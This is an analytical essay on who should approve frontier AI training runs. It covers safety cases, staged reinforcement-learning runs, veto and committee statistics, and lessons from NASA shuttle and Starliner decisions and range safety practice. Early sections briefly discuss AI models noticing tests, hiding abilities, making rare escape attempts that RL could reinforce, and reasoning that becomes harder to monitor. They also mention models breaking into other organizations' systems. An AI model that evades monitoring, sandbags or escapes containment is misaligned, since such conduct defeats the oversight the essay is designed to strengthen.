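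Staff can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs that it has noticed a test. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned OpenAI's oversight bodies that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". They had a quarrel with OpenAI, which had already fired them, but they knew the subject well. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program, and Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders seem to share at least some of the concern, because they want the first of their proposed industry checks to cover how well people can monitor a model.

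A safety case is stronger when it doesn't depend too heavily on the model's good behavior in tests. A developer can instead assume that the model is hostile and ask whether containment and monitoring would still work. That argument needs evidence about the model's abilities but not its intentions. However, a model might hide its abilities too, and the argument gets harder to make as models become better at finding security flaws.

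### What small runs reveal about large ones

In August 2026, OpenAI held its largest planned RL run while it carried out "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to gather evidence that the model would behave, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Starting small is sensible because a small run costs less and should do less damage if it goes wrong.

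But a small run can miss rare behavior. Suppose a model would try to escape once in every million attempts at a task. A run of 100,000 attempts would have only about a one in ten chance of showing this even once, while a run of 50 million would show it about 50 times. If an escape leads to a high score, RL also makes further escapes more likely, so behavior that was rare in the small run can become common in the large one.

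Tests on short tasks can mislead in the same way. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. A model could obey a restriction throughout an hour of testing and forget it on the second day of a real task. Training the models to remember instructions helped them obey restrictions for longer, but the developers first had to let a model work long enough to see the problem.

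Increasing the size of a run in stages deals with part of this problem, especially if a wrong prediction at one stage blocks the next. The large run then provides evidence too, if somebody examines it while it can still be stopped. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including at intermediate checkpoints. Even with stages, the evidence for the last increase in size always comes from something smaller.

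### Authors who want the run to go ahead

The people who know enough to write a safety case for a training run have usually spent months preparing for that run. This can bias the safety case even if they are honest, because they may look harder for evidence that the run is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the case full of errors and concluded that it had missed the main dangers. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they used the case to document what they already believed. An AI developer whose earlier runs have all ended well could easily make the same mistake.

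OpenAI shows signs of similar pressure. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives about weak security months before the company's models broke into other organizations' systems. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to release models on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

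If Robinson is right, a written safety case will not achieve much, because a company in a hurry can rush it. Defenders can answer that it gives a worried employee specific claims to challenge. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that it can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the team has been careful. The dissent report and the vetoes are meant to correct for the writers' enthusiasm. They are an improvement on a case that only its writers have examined, but the objector, the writers and the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for a company that wants the model.

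Outsiders could judge the process better if OpenAI published how often dissent reports had changed a run and how often leaders had used a veto. A long series of approvals without changes might mean either that the teams were planning their runs well or that nobody was willing to object.

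## One decider, a committee or several vetoes

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run. A company could instead let one executive decide or have a committee vote, as biosafety committees do.

A single decider can act quickly, and everybody knows whom to hold responsible. But if that person is mistaken, or too fond of the project, nobody else can stop the run. A committee can combine what its members know, because a security engineer may notice a flaw in the sandbox that an expert in reinforcement learning would miss. But its members can also blame one another when something goes wrong. Separate vetoes protect against one person's bad judgment, since any other veto holder can stop a dangerous run, but they also let one overcautious person block a safe run.

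### What three reviewers would catch

Suppose three reviewers examine every proposed run. Each notices a fatal flaw 70 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe run 10 percent of the time. Assume for now that they make mistakes independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

| Rule for stopping a run | Fatal flaws caught | Safe runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
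| One reviewer decides alone | 70% | 10% |
| At least two of the three object | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three objects | 97.3% | 27.1% |

If each of three reviewers has a veto, a flaw gets through only if all three miss it, a 2.7 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A safe run goes ahead only if nobody objects, a 72.9 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A majority vote catches a flaw if exactly two reviewers notice it (44.1 percent) or all three do (34.3 percent), for a total of 78.4 percent.

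The majority does better than a lone reviewer on both counts. Choosing between a majority and vetoes is harder, because it depends on how common fatal flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 5 in every 100 proposed runs have a fatal flaw, vetoes catch about one more of those five than a majority would, and wrongly stop about 23 more of the 95 safe runs. Vetoes are then the better rule if missing a flaw is more than about 24 times as bad as stopping a safe run. That is easy to believe when a wrongful stop means a two-week delay and the flaw could kill people. If only 1 run in 1,000 has a fatal flaw, missing it has to be almost 1,300 times as bad for vetoes to be the better rule.

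### When the reviewers share a blind spot

The 97.3 percent figure is doubtful if all the reviewers read the same safety case. Suppose a quarter of fatal flaws can't be detected from that document. Each reviewer could still catch 70 percent of all fatal flaws by catching about 93 percent of the detectable ones, but the three reviewers together would catch only about 75 percent of the total, instead of 97.3 percent.

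In this example, giving one reviewer an independent source of evidence helps far more than adding seven reviewers. Ten people with vetoes and the same document would still catch 75 percent of flaws, and if their wrongful objections were independent, they would stop 65 percent of safe runs. Suppose instead that one of the original three sets the document aside and runs separate tests, which catch 70 percent of flaws of every kind, including those the document hides. The three would then catch 92.4 percent together, with no more wrongful stops than before.

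The blind spot also weakens the case for vetoes. When three reviewers share it, a majority vote catches 74 percent of flaws, almost as many as vetoes do, and wrongly stops far fewer safe runs. A company whose leaders all rely on one document therefore catches few extra flaws by giving each leader a veto, and wrongly stops far more safe runs.

An Ariane 5 rocket had a shared error of this kind in January 2018. Staff had given the same incorrect value to both of its inertial units, which sense the rocket's direction, according to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018). A second unit protects against a breakdown in the first, but here both were wrong in the same way. The rocket flew about 20 degrees off course and left two satellites in the wrong orbit. Quality checks before the launch had also missed the error, according to Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous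 navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018).

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each independently write a program to the same specification, then ran every program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on 1,255 of the cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. This was partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Reviewers from different departments, or even different organizations, could miss the same problem for the same reason.

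### How groups affect judgment

The classic evidence for pooling judgments comes from a livestock fair where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The median was off by less than 1 percent, while a typical guess was off by about 3 percent. The visitors wrote their guesses on separate tickets, so many of their errors canceled out.

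Talking can undo this. Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland five times, and showed some of them the others' answers between rounds. In their 2011 paper, they found that those students' answers drew closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Another problem with committees is that members often don't mention what only they know. Psychologists test this by giving some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member, so that the group must combine the scattered facts to find the best option. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. A committee chosen for its mix of specialists is exposed to this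 problem because each member knows things the others don't.

Some people also go along with answers they can see are wrong. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had each of 123 students judge the length of lines in a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The students agreed with the actors on 37 percent of these trials, though people judging alone were wrong less than 1 percent of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the errors fell by about three-quarters. Judging a training run among colleagues is very different from judging lines among strangers, but the colleagues have harder evidence to interpret and more to lose by objecting.

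The best-known idea in this field, groupthink, has weaker support. Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives, and he blamed this for the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He worked mostly from decisions he already knew had ended badly. Later experiments gave mixed results, and researchers have not agreed on how large the effect is.

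The finding most relevant to vetoes is that people do less when they think others will act. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and hear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before the voice cut out, 85 percent of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled the research in 2011 and found a smaller effect, about a third of a standard deviation, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

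A reviewer who knows that two others hold vetoes may read less carefully. If each reviewer's chance of catching a flaw fell from 70 to 33 percent, the three together would catch 70 percent of flaws, no better than one careful reviewer. A company can guard against this by making each reviewer answerable for a particular claim in the safety case. It can also collect everyone's written estimate of the risk before they meet, so that the reviewers don't influence each other's estimates.

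### A more senior signature for a larger risk

The US military lets one official accept a risk, but the choice of official depends on how large the risk is. The rules are in a standard called MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which an Air Force supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites. Staff rate each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and by its probability. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level, and the level determines who signs. Slides published by the NDIA (2014), a defense industry association, list the officials. For a catastrophic hazard, meaning one that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million, the rules work like this:

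| Rated probability | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The Component Acquisition Executive, who heads purchasing for a military service or agency |
| Remote | Serious | An official at the level of Program Executive Officer, above the program manager |
| Improbable, generally below one in a million | Medium | The program manager |

The official must sign before the program exposes anybody to the hazard. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people exposed, equal in rank to the signer, must also formally agree. AI companies have no such representative for the public. Acceptance covers only a given system configuration and given conditions of use, according to another set of NDIA slides, so a program may need a new signature if the risk increases.

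The idea is sensible because senior officials can delay a program or find more money for it, and they are usually less attached to it than its manager. They also don't have time to examine every minor hazard.

Whoever rates the risk also determines who must sign, which is the weak point. Program managers answer for cost, schedule and performance, and they also run the process that produces the ratings. Suppose a missile program's engineers consider a fatal fire "unlikely, but possible" during a missile's life. The fire is then rated remote, so the manager needs a superior's signature and the agreement of the command whose people are exposed. If the manager persuades the engineers that everyone can assume the fire won't happen, the rating drops to improbable, and the manager can sign without the superior or the exposed command. Without accident data, choosing between the two ratings is a matter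 of judgment, and an honest manager could easily lean toward the convenient one.

The standard does offer some protection. It gives data preference over verbal descriptions and requires the program to keep its ratings in a tracking system open to both the government and the contractor, so an investigator could find out that a rating had changed. But this helps before an accident only if someone with no stake in the schedule is checking the ratings.

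The severity scale is also too short for AI. A hazard that might kill one technician and a hazard that might kill a million people both count as catastrophic, so under the standard table a program manager could accept either if it was rated improbable. An AI company that copied the scheme would need more levels at the top. It would also do better to choose the signer by severity alone, because probability estimates for unprecedented disasters are unreliable. A team that wanted a junior signature would then have to argue that a run could not do much harm, which is harder than arguing that it probably won't. Alternatively, somebody outside the project could set the rating.

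Officials may approve a new edition of the standard. A Defense Department working group assessed the current edition and found 62 gaps, according to slides from the NDIA (2024).

### The range safety officer

At US rocket ranges, one person, the range safety officer, can order the destruction of a rocket in flight without asking anybody. The Space Force calls this person the Mission Flight Control Officer. Space Systems Command (2022), which runs the two main Space Force ranges, describes the officer as the "sole decision-making authority" for rockets that receive the destruct signal from the ground. A committee would be too slow. At NASA's range on Wallops Island, Virginia, safety staff often have only seconds to act (Null, Daiker and colleagues, *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*, 2019).

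The range supplies the officer who can destroy a rocket in flight, so a launch company cannot put its own employee in the job. Under Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), the range's safety staff work with the company before the flight to settle the criteria for destroying the rocket. The officer may destroy a rocket that crosses lines drawn to protect people, or one that the officer judges too erratic to fly on safely. The criteria also cover a rocket whose performance is unknown and which could still break the safety limits. The officer still has to use judgment, but nobody has to negotiate the criteria during the flight. The range also records the officer's communications, starting ten minutes before launch.

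The officer has no personal stake in the mission, but the Space Force often does, because it needs rockets to carry its own satellites. The officer's authority is also narrower before launch. They can halt a countdown over faulty range equipment, but on government missions the range commander can waive a mandatory safety requirement.

A lone officer can stop a safe flight or let a dangerous one continue. In May 2017, safety staff from White Sands terminated the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket four minutes after liftoff because ground equipment had lost contact with it. The rocket was on a safe path, according to the U.S. Army's *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*. SpaceNews reported Rocket Lab's finding that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment, while the company's own equipment showed a normal flight. The officials had followed their procedure,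 which is reasonable when nobody can track the rocket. Before a flight, Space Force planners work out how quickly a rocket could endanger people after tracking is lost, and the officer cannot wait longer than that for the data to return. A second officer would probably have made the same decision from the same screens, though a second source of data might have saved the flight.

The Ariane 5 rocket that went off course in 2018 may be an example of the opposite mistake. It passed close to Kourou, French Guiana, and Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* described local concern that nobody had tried to destroy it.

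The growing number of launches also puts pressure on range safety staff. The two main US spaceports went from about 10 launches a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 in the mid-2020s. *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) describes how Space Force leaders changed the attitude to safety from "no because" to "yes if". Schill, a Space Force officer, thinks this worked without sacrificing public safety. At Wallops, managers cut an assistant's post from the safety console and gave its duties to the range safety officer, even though they expected launches to rise from about five a year to nearly 20.

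When a commercial launch from a Space Force range needs an exemption from shared safety rules, the range's safety office and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launch, review the request together, and either can veto it. However, under a 2021 agreement, the FAA accepts the Space Force's safety analyses and the Space Force accepts the FAA's decisions on licensed launches. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but as with the two nuclear agencies, one faulty analysis could mislead both the FAA and the Space Force.

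## How NASA decides to launch

Before a range safety officer takes over the launch of a NASA crew, one official decides whether the rocket should fly. The official makes this decision at a meeting called a flight readiness review, after asking the senior people responsible for each part of the mission whether they support launching. NASA has lost two space shuttle crews, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. Both times, engineers had worried beforehand about the problem that destroyed the shuttle, and managers went ahead without resolving it.

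### The flight readiness review

Private companies now carry NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) sets out how such a flight wins approval:

1. The company certifies that its spacecraft and rocket are ready and gives NASA the evidence.
2. Each NASA office involved confirms that its own tasks are complete and logs the evidence for each one in a database. An office that can't confirm something because of unplanned work files an exception, which describes the risk and gives a date for finishing the work. An exception normally covers a single flight.
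3. The manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program chairs a first review. The company presents the risks that remain, and NASA's offices report unresolved problems and formal dissents.
4. The associate administrator for space operations chairs a second review for the whole agency. The board includes the managers of the program, the station and the company, NASA's chief engineer, its safety and medical chiefs, and the directors of three NASA centers. Here NASA and the company formally accept the remaining risk.
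5. Shortly before launch, the company leads a final review, where its managers and NASA's check that nobody has left required work unfinished and jointly decide whether to proceed.

At the end of the program and agency reviews, the chair polls the board. Members speak mainly for their own specialty, but must also consider whether the whole discussion has reached a logical conclusion. The chair must take their answers into account but decides alone, so the poll is not a vote.

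Approval can work differently in the last minutes before a launch. When NASA puts a payload on a commercial rocket, it requires a "Go" from everyone polled about five minutes before liftoff, so any of them can stop the launch. By then they are judging whether anything has gone wrong since the reviews, and they have no time to argue about it.

A crewed flight also needs two more reviews before the astronauts come home, because the spacecraft may have developed faults in orbit. NASA keeps the signed certificates, the poll checklist, an audio recording, and minutes detailed enough for a reader to follow the "decision logic".

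### Challenger

The reviews had the same basic structure in 1986. Contractors certified their hardware, and serious concerns had to go up through several levels to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator in charge of space flight.

On the evening of January 27, forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between booster segments. Cold rubber is stiff, so the seals might not close the joints before hot gas leaked through. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Even on that flight, gas had leaked past the first of the two seals in a joint.

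Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, found the evidence inconclusive, partly because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour, and two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed and faxed it.

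Contractors normally had to prove that their hardware was ready. Lund later testified that this time he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered the matter settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation, and they did not tell Moore or the manager of the shuttle program about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

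### Three explanations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had sincerely believed that the boosters were safe enough. When she began studying the records, she had expected to find what many people had concluded, that the managers had knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule.

The designers intended that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The next flight went well, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process and could now also cite the earlier flights as experience. By 1985, they expected damage that would have alarmed them in 1981. Vaughan called this the normalization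 of deviance. It is hard to notice from inside because each decision departs only a little from the last. An AI company could make the same mistake if it excused a brief sandbox escape because no harm resulted, and later cited that escape as a reason not to worry about a longer one.

The presidential commission put more weight on the schedule. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990, and the effort was already stretching its staff and its supply of spare parts. Vaughan agreed that this pressure was real, but she thought it had worked slowly, by shaping what people regarded as normal. The difference affects the remedy, because punishment might deter managers who knowingly gamble but will do little for those who sincerely misjudge a risk. Those who misjudge it need reviewers who have not spent years getting used to the same problem.

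In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts because none of the 13 they sent to NASA showed O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. The commission made that comparison after the accident. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. Mulloy's example of a leak at 75°F also looks much weaker beside the 17 flights at 66°F or above that had no damage.

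Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had confused air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that the engineers did not have all the figures that night. The engineers had made the right recommendation with the charts they had, and the managers rejected it for lack of proof, though a better chart might have persuaded somebody. If the people who wanted to launch had been required to prove it was safe, the same thin data would have been a reason to wait. Vaughan's theory explains well why the boosters were still flying in 1986, but the burden of proof seems to have mattered more than the charts or the schedule in the decision on that last evening.

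### Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. But foam fell off on most flights, and staff came to treat the damage as a routine repair. Pieces had broken off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on at least six flights before Columbia's last. One of those pieces damaged a booster in October 2002, and managers cleared the next flight without redesigning the ramp.

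On January 16, 2003, a suitcase-size piece of foam weighing 1.67 pounds broke off the ramp 82 seconds after liftoff and hit Columbia's left wing, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006). Launch films showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, and the board that later investigated the accident found three separate requests for these images.

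Linda Ham chaired the team that managed the mission and had the authority to pursue the pictures. She asked who needed them, but the people she consulted couldn't name a formal requirement, and on January 22 she ended the effort. She did not speak to the engineers who were analyzing the strike. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the mission's managers. Without the pictures, his team had to rely on a computer model tested only with debris hundreds of times smaller. Ham's team accepted a summary of the analysis that found no danger to the crew. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing through a hole the foam had made, and Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

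The investigators observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have to prove it was safe. The engineers also needed evidence of damage to the wing before they could get the pictures that would show it. Asking for pictures would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake. The pictures might not have saved the crew, but the investigators thought a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been possible, though difficult, if NASA had discovered the hole early in the flight.

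Vaughan, who advised the investigators, saw the normalization of deviance again, because years of harmless foam strikes had taught managers to expect the next one to be harmless too. Schedule pressure also contributed. NASA had promised to finish a major stage of the space station by February 2004, and a serious foam problem would have delayed it. A manager who is short of time has an extra reason to believe that a familiar problem is harmless.

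### Engineers outside the program

The Columbia investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle program. NASA went further and created three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the idea to the investigators' recommendation.

Under NASA's (2024) rules for space projects, these authorities get their powers from the Administrator, who heads the agency, through a chain separate from project management. Their pay comes from outside the project, and managers at their home center write their performance reviews, so a project manager can't easily punish them for an unwelcome opinion. But the project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority, which could favor somebody agreeable. When a safety risk remains, the relevant authority must formally concur with the decision.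 If the risk could harm people, those people or their representative must also consent, and the project manager must formally accept the risk.

Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement over something the person judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Preferring another option isn't enough. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, which describes an earlier version of the process, gives "I can live with it" as an example of an objection that doesn't qualify.

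If there is time, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. Managers must record their decision and send it to the dissenter, who may appeal as far as the Administrator. A dissent is not a veto, because the project manager may go ahead in the meantime after telling more senior officials. The process makes it much harder for a middle manager to keep an objection from the final decision-maker, as happened in 1986. But someone still has to raise the objection, and Rocha, for example, never sent his email.

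### STS-121

The first big test came in June 2006, when NASA reviewed STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The problem was again foam on the tank. A one-pound piece had come off on the previous flight, and NASA had removed the part it came from. That left 37 smaller patches, called ice/frost ramps, which covered metal fittings on the tank. Engineers had found cracks under the foam.

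The largest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds. Models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and one that size could cause a catastrophe, depending on where and when it hit. Engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected foam from a ramp to cause catastrophic damage within about 100 flights. It was the first time NASA had flown a shuttle with a system formally rated an unacceptable risk, according to Harwood. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program manager, decided the risk was too great for him to accept himself and referred it to the agency's leaders.

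The review lasted two days. In the poll, Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, were both no-go. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) described opposition in other parts of the engineering and safety organizations too. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. He explained his reasons at a press conference the same day, in *SpaceRef's NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript) (2006)*:

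- The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had never caused the loss of a vehicle.
- If foam did damage the orbiter, it would still reach orbit, and the crew could shelter on the space station. The station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA could launch a rescue shuttle in about 41.
- Nobody yet had a better ramp. One new design had already failed in a wind tunnel, and a hasty change could make things worse.
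- The shuttle had to retire in 2010. Waiting now would crowd the remaining station flights into the last years, when the schedule pressure would be worse.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous strike, 114 flights in a row would avoid one about 32 percent of the time, so the record was compatible with the engineers' rating. Griffin's plan to fly only a few times before a redesign was a stronger reason. At 1 in 100, three flights carry about a 3 percent chance of losing a shuttle, while 17, roughly the number NASA had left, carry about 16 percent.

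Griffin also exaggerated when he said that NASA was not risking the crew. Astronauts stranded on the station would have depended on a rescue shuttle with the same ramps. O'Connor admitted that launching it would be a hard decision, though he considered the risk to the crew acceptable.

O'Connor and Scolese signed the flight certificate and wrote on it by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. This puzzled reporters, and O'Connor explained that the risk was unacceptable for the program to take but that the Administrator could accept it. He had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. He saw no reason to appeal, because Griffin would have heard the appeal and had already decided after being in the room.

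Griffin rejected the idea that a launch should need everyone's agreement. "Advisors advise," he said, and the Administrator has to decide. That is a fair defense of having a single decider, but it leaves a dissenter with no one else to appeal to if the decider has already formed a view. Griffin, an engineer himself, sometimes did his own analysis. *In the Hot Seat* (Kummer and Stevens, 2016) describes how, after lightning struck the launch pad before another shuttle flight that summer, he worked out over dinner that some critical electronics were fine and showed an engineer the calculation on a napkin. Even if he was right, it must be harder to dispute a calculation when the person who made it will also hear the appeal.

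Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later. The landing is almost no evidence of who was right, since even if the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100, the shuttle would come home safely 99 times out of 100. The process is easier to judge. Unlike Moore in 1986, Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and he gave reasons that others could check. He also said openly that the schedule had influenced him. NASA did fly with a risk that it had itself rated unacceptable, and a critic could call that normalization of deviance with better documentation. But NASA kept the rating and did not relabel the foam as routine, which left the program under pressure to redesign the ramps.

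### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. As it approached, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in it.

Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters on the ground but still could not reliably predict how Starliner's would behave on the way back. Boeing believed the capsule was safe enough for the crew, but on August 24, NASA's leaders decided to bring it home empty and keep the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could return them. The astronauts' mission, planned for about eight days, lasted more than nine months.

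Starliner landed safely in September, but a different thruster failed during the return, this time in the crew module. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators found that only one thruster remained to control the capsule's movement in one direction, and that anyone on board would have died if it had failed too. The safe landing could still easily have persuaded people that NASA had been too cautious.

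The investigators' report, which NASA released in February 2026, is much more critical of the decision to launch. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights. Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, complained that investigations of those flights had often ended before the cause was found, with either a fix or a decision to accept the failure as unexplained. Even before the first flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits, and NASA accepted that risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. The pattern closely resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings.

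The program was also under a lot of schedule pressure. Because the launch date kept slipping, the program spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (Central Florida Public Media, 2026) reports that Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA also badly wanted a second company that could carry astronauts, so that it would not depend entirely on SpaceX. The investigators named this as a root cause because it had led the program to accept more risk.

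In interviews, 66 people described how NASA and Boeing had made decisions. Some felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe for the crew's return, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling in meetings. The team managing the mission published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case the crew's return was decided there.

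The doubters prevailed in the end, and NASA rightly treated its uncertainty about the thrusters as a reason not to use them. Caution kept the astronauts in space for months longer and embarrassed Boeing, but a SpaceX capsule gave them a safer way home, which made the decision easier. A company deciding whether to stop a training run might also find it easier to be cautious if it had already prepared an alternative, such as an earlier checkpoint.

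### How far the reforms worked

The reforms after Columbia seem to have made it easier for objections to reach NASA's leadership. In 2006 two of the agency's most senior technical officials could say no-go in front of the Administrator and keep their jobs. Hale recalled that before Columbia, people had often voiced their doubts only in the hall outside the meeting. But on Starliner, people again felt that they had to prove the danger, even though the technical authorities and the dissent rule were in place. A formal right to appeal helps with one large disagreement, but it helps less when optimists set the tone over months of meetings.

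Independence is also of limited use to reviewers who lack information. A chief engineer outside the program can't properly assess a thruster if NASA never obtained its test results. The Starliner investigators named NASA's early "hands-off approach" to its commercial partners as another root cause because it left the agency without enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft.

Some of the confusion arose because NASA did not declare the thruster failures a mishap at the time. A declaration would have clarified who was responsible for deciding what to do about them. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, thought that a prompt declaration would have dramatically improved the debate over the crew's return. In 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Nobody had been hurt, but NASA (2026) explained that the classification recognized the potential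 for a significant mishap. Classifying a near miss by what could have happened is sound, but NASA did so about 20 months late.

In May 2026 Isaacman made Amit Kshatriya, the agency's top civil servant, its chief engineer as well, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). Under the 2024 rules those posts were separate steps in the chain of technical authority, so an engineer with an objection now has one fewer person to persuade and one fewer to appeal to. The divisions that run NASA's missions now report directly to Isaacman, which keeps Kshatriya from being both their boss and their chief technical critic. But Isaacman is now the direct superior of the people who want to launch, as well as the final person to hear appeals against them.

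## Who signs at the AI companies

AI companies' published policies usually specify who approves a model's release, but few specify who must approve the start of a training run. NASA's rules, by contrast, specify which official decides whether a crew should fly.

The table below shows who holds which power. Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's follows the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement yet. The other rows follow 2025 policies, which those companies may have revised since.

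| Company | Who advises | Who decides on release | Who oversees or can overrule | Who approves the start of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who draft the risk assessment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve in one special case | The same two approve development plans, but no rule requires a decision before each run |
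| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | A board committee oversees, and the board can reverse decisions | Nobody named in the framework; newer guidelines give senior leaders vetoes over reinforcement learning runs |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Internal safety councils | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Nobody named |
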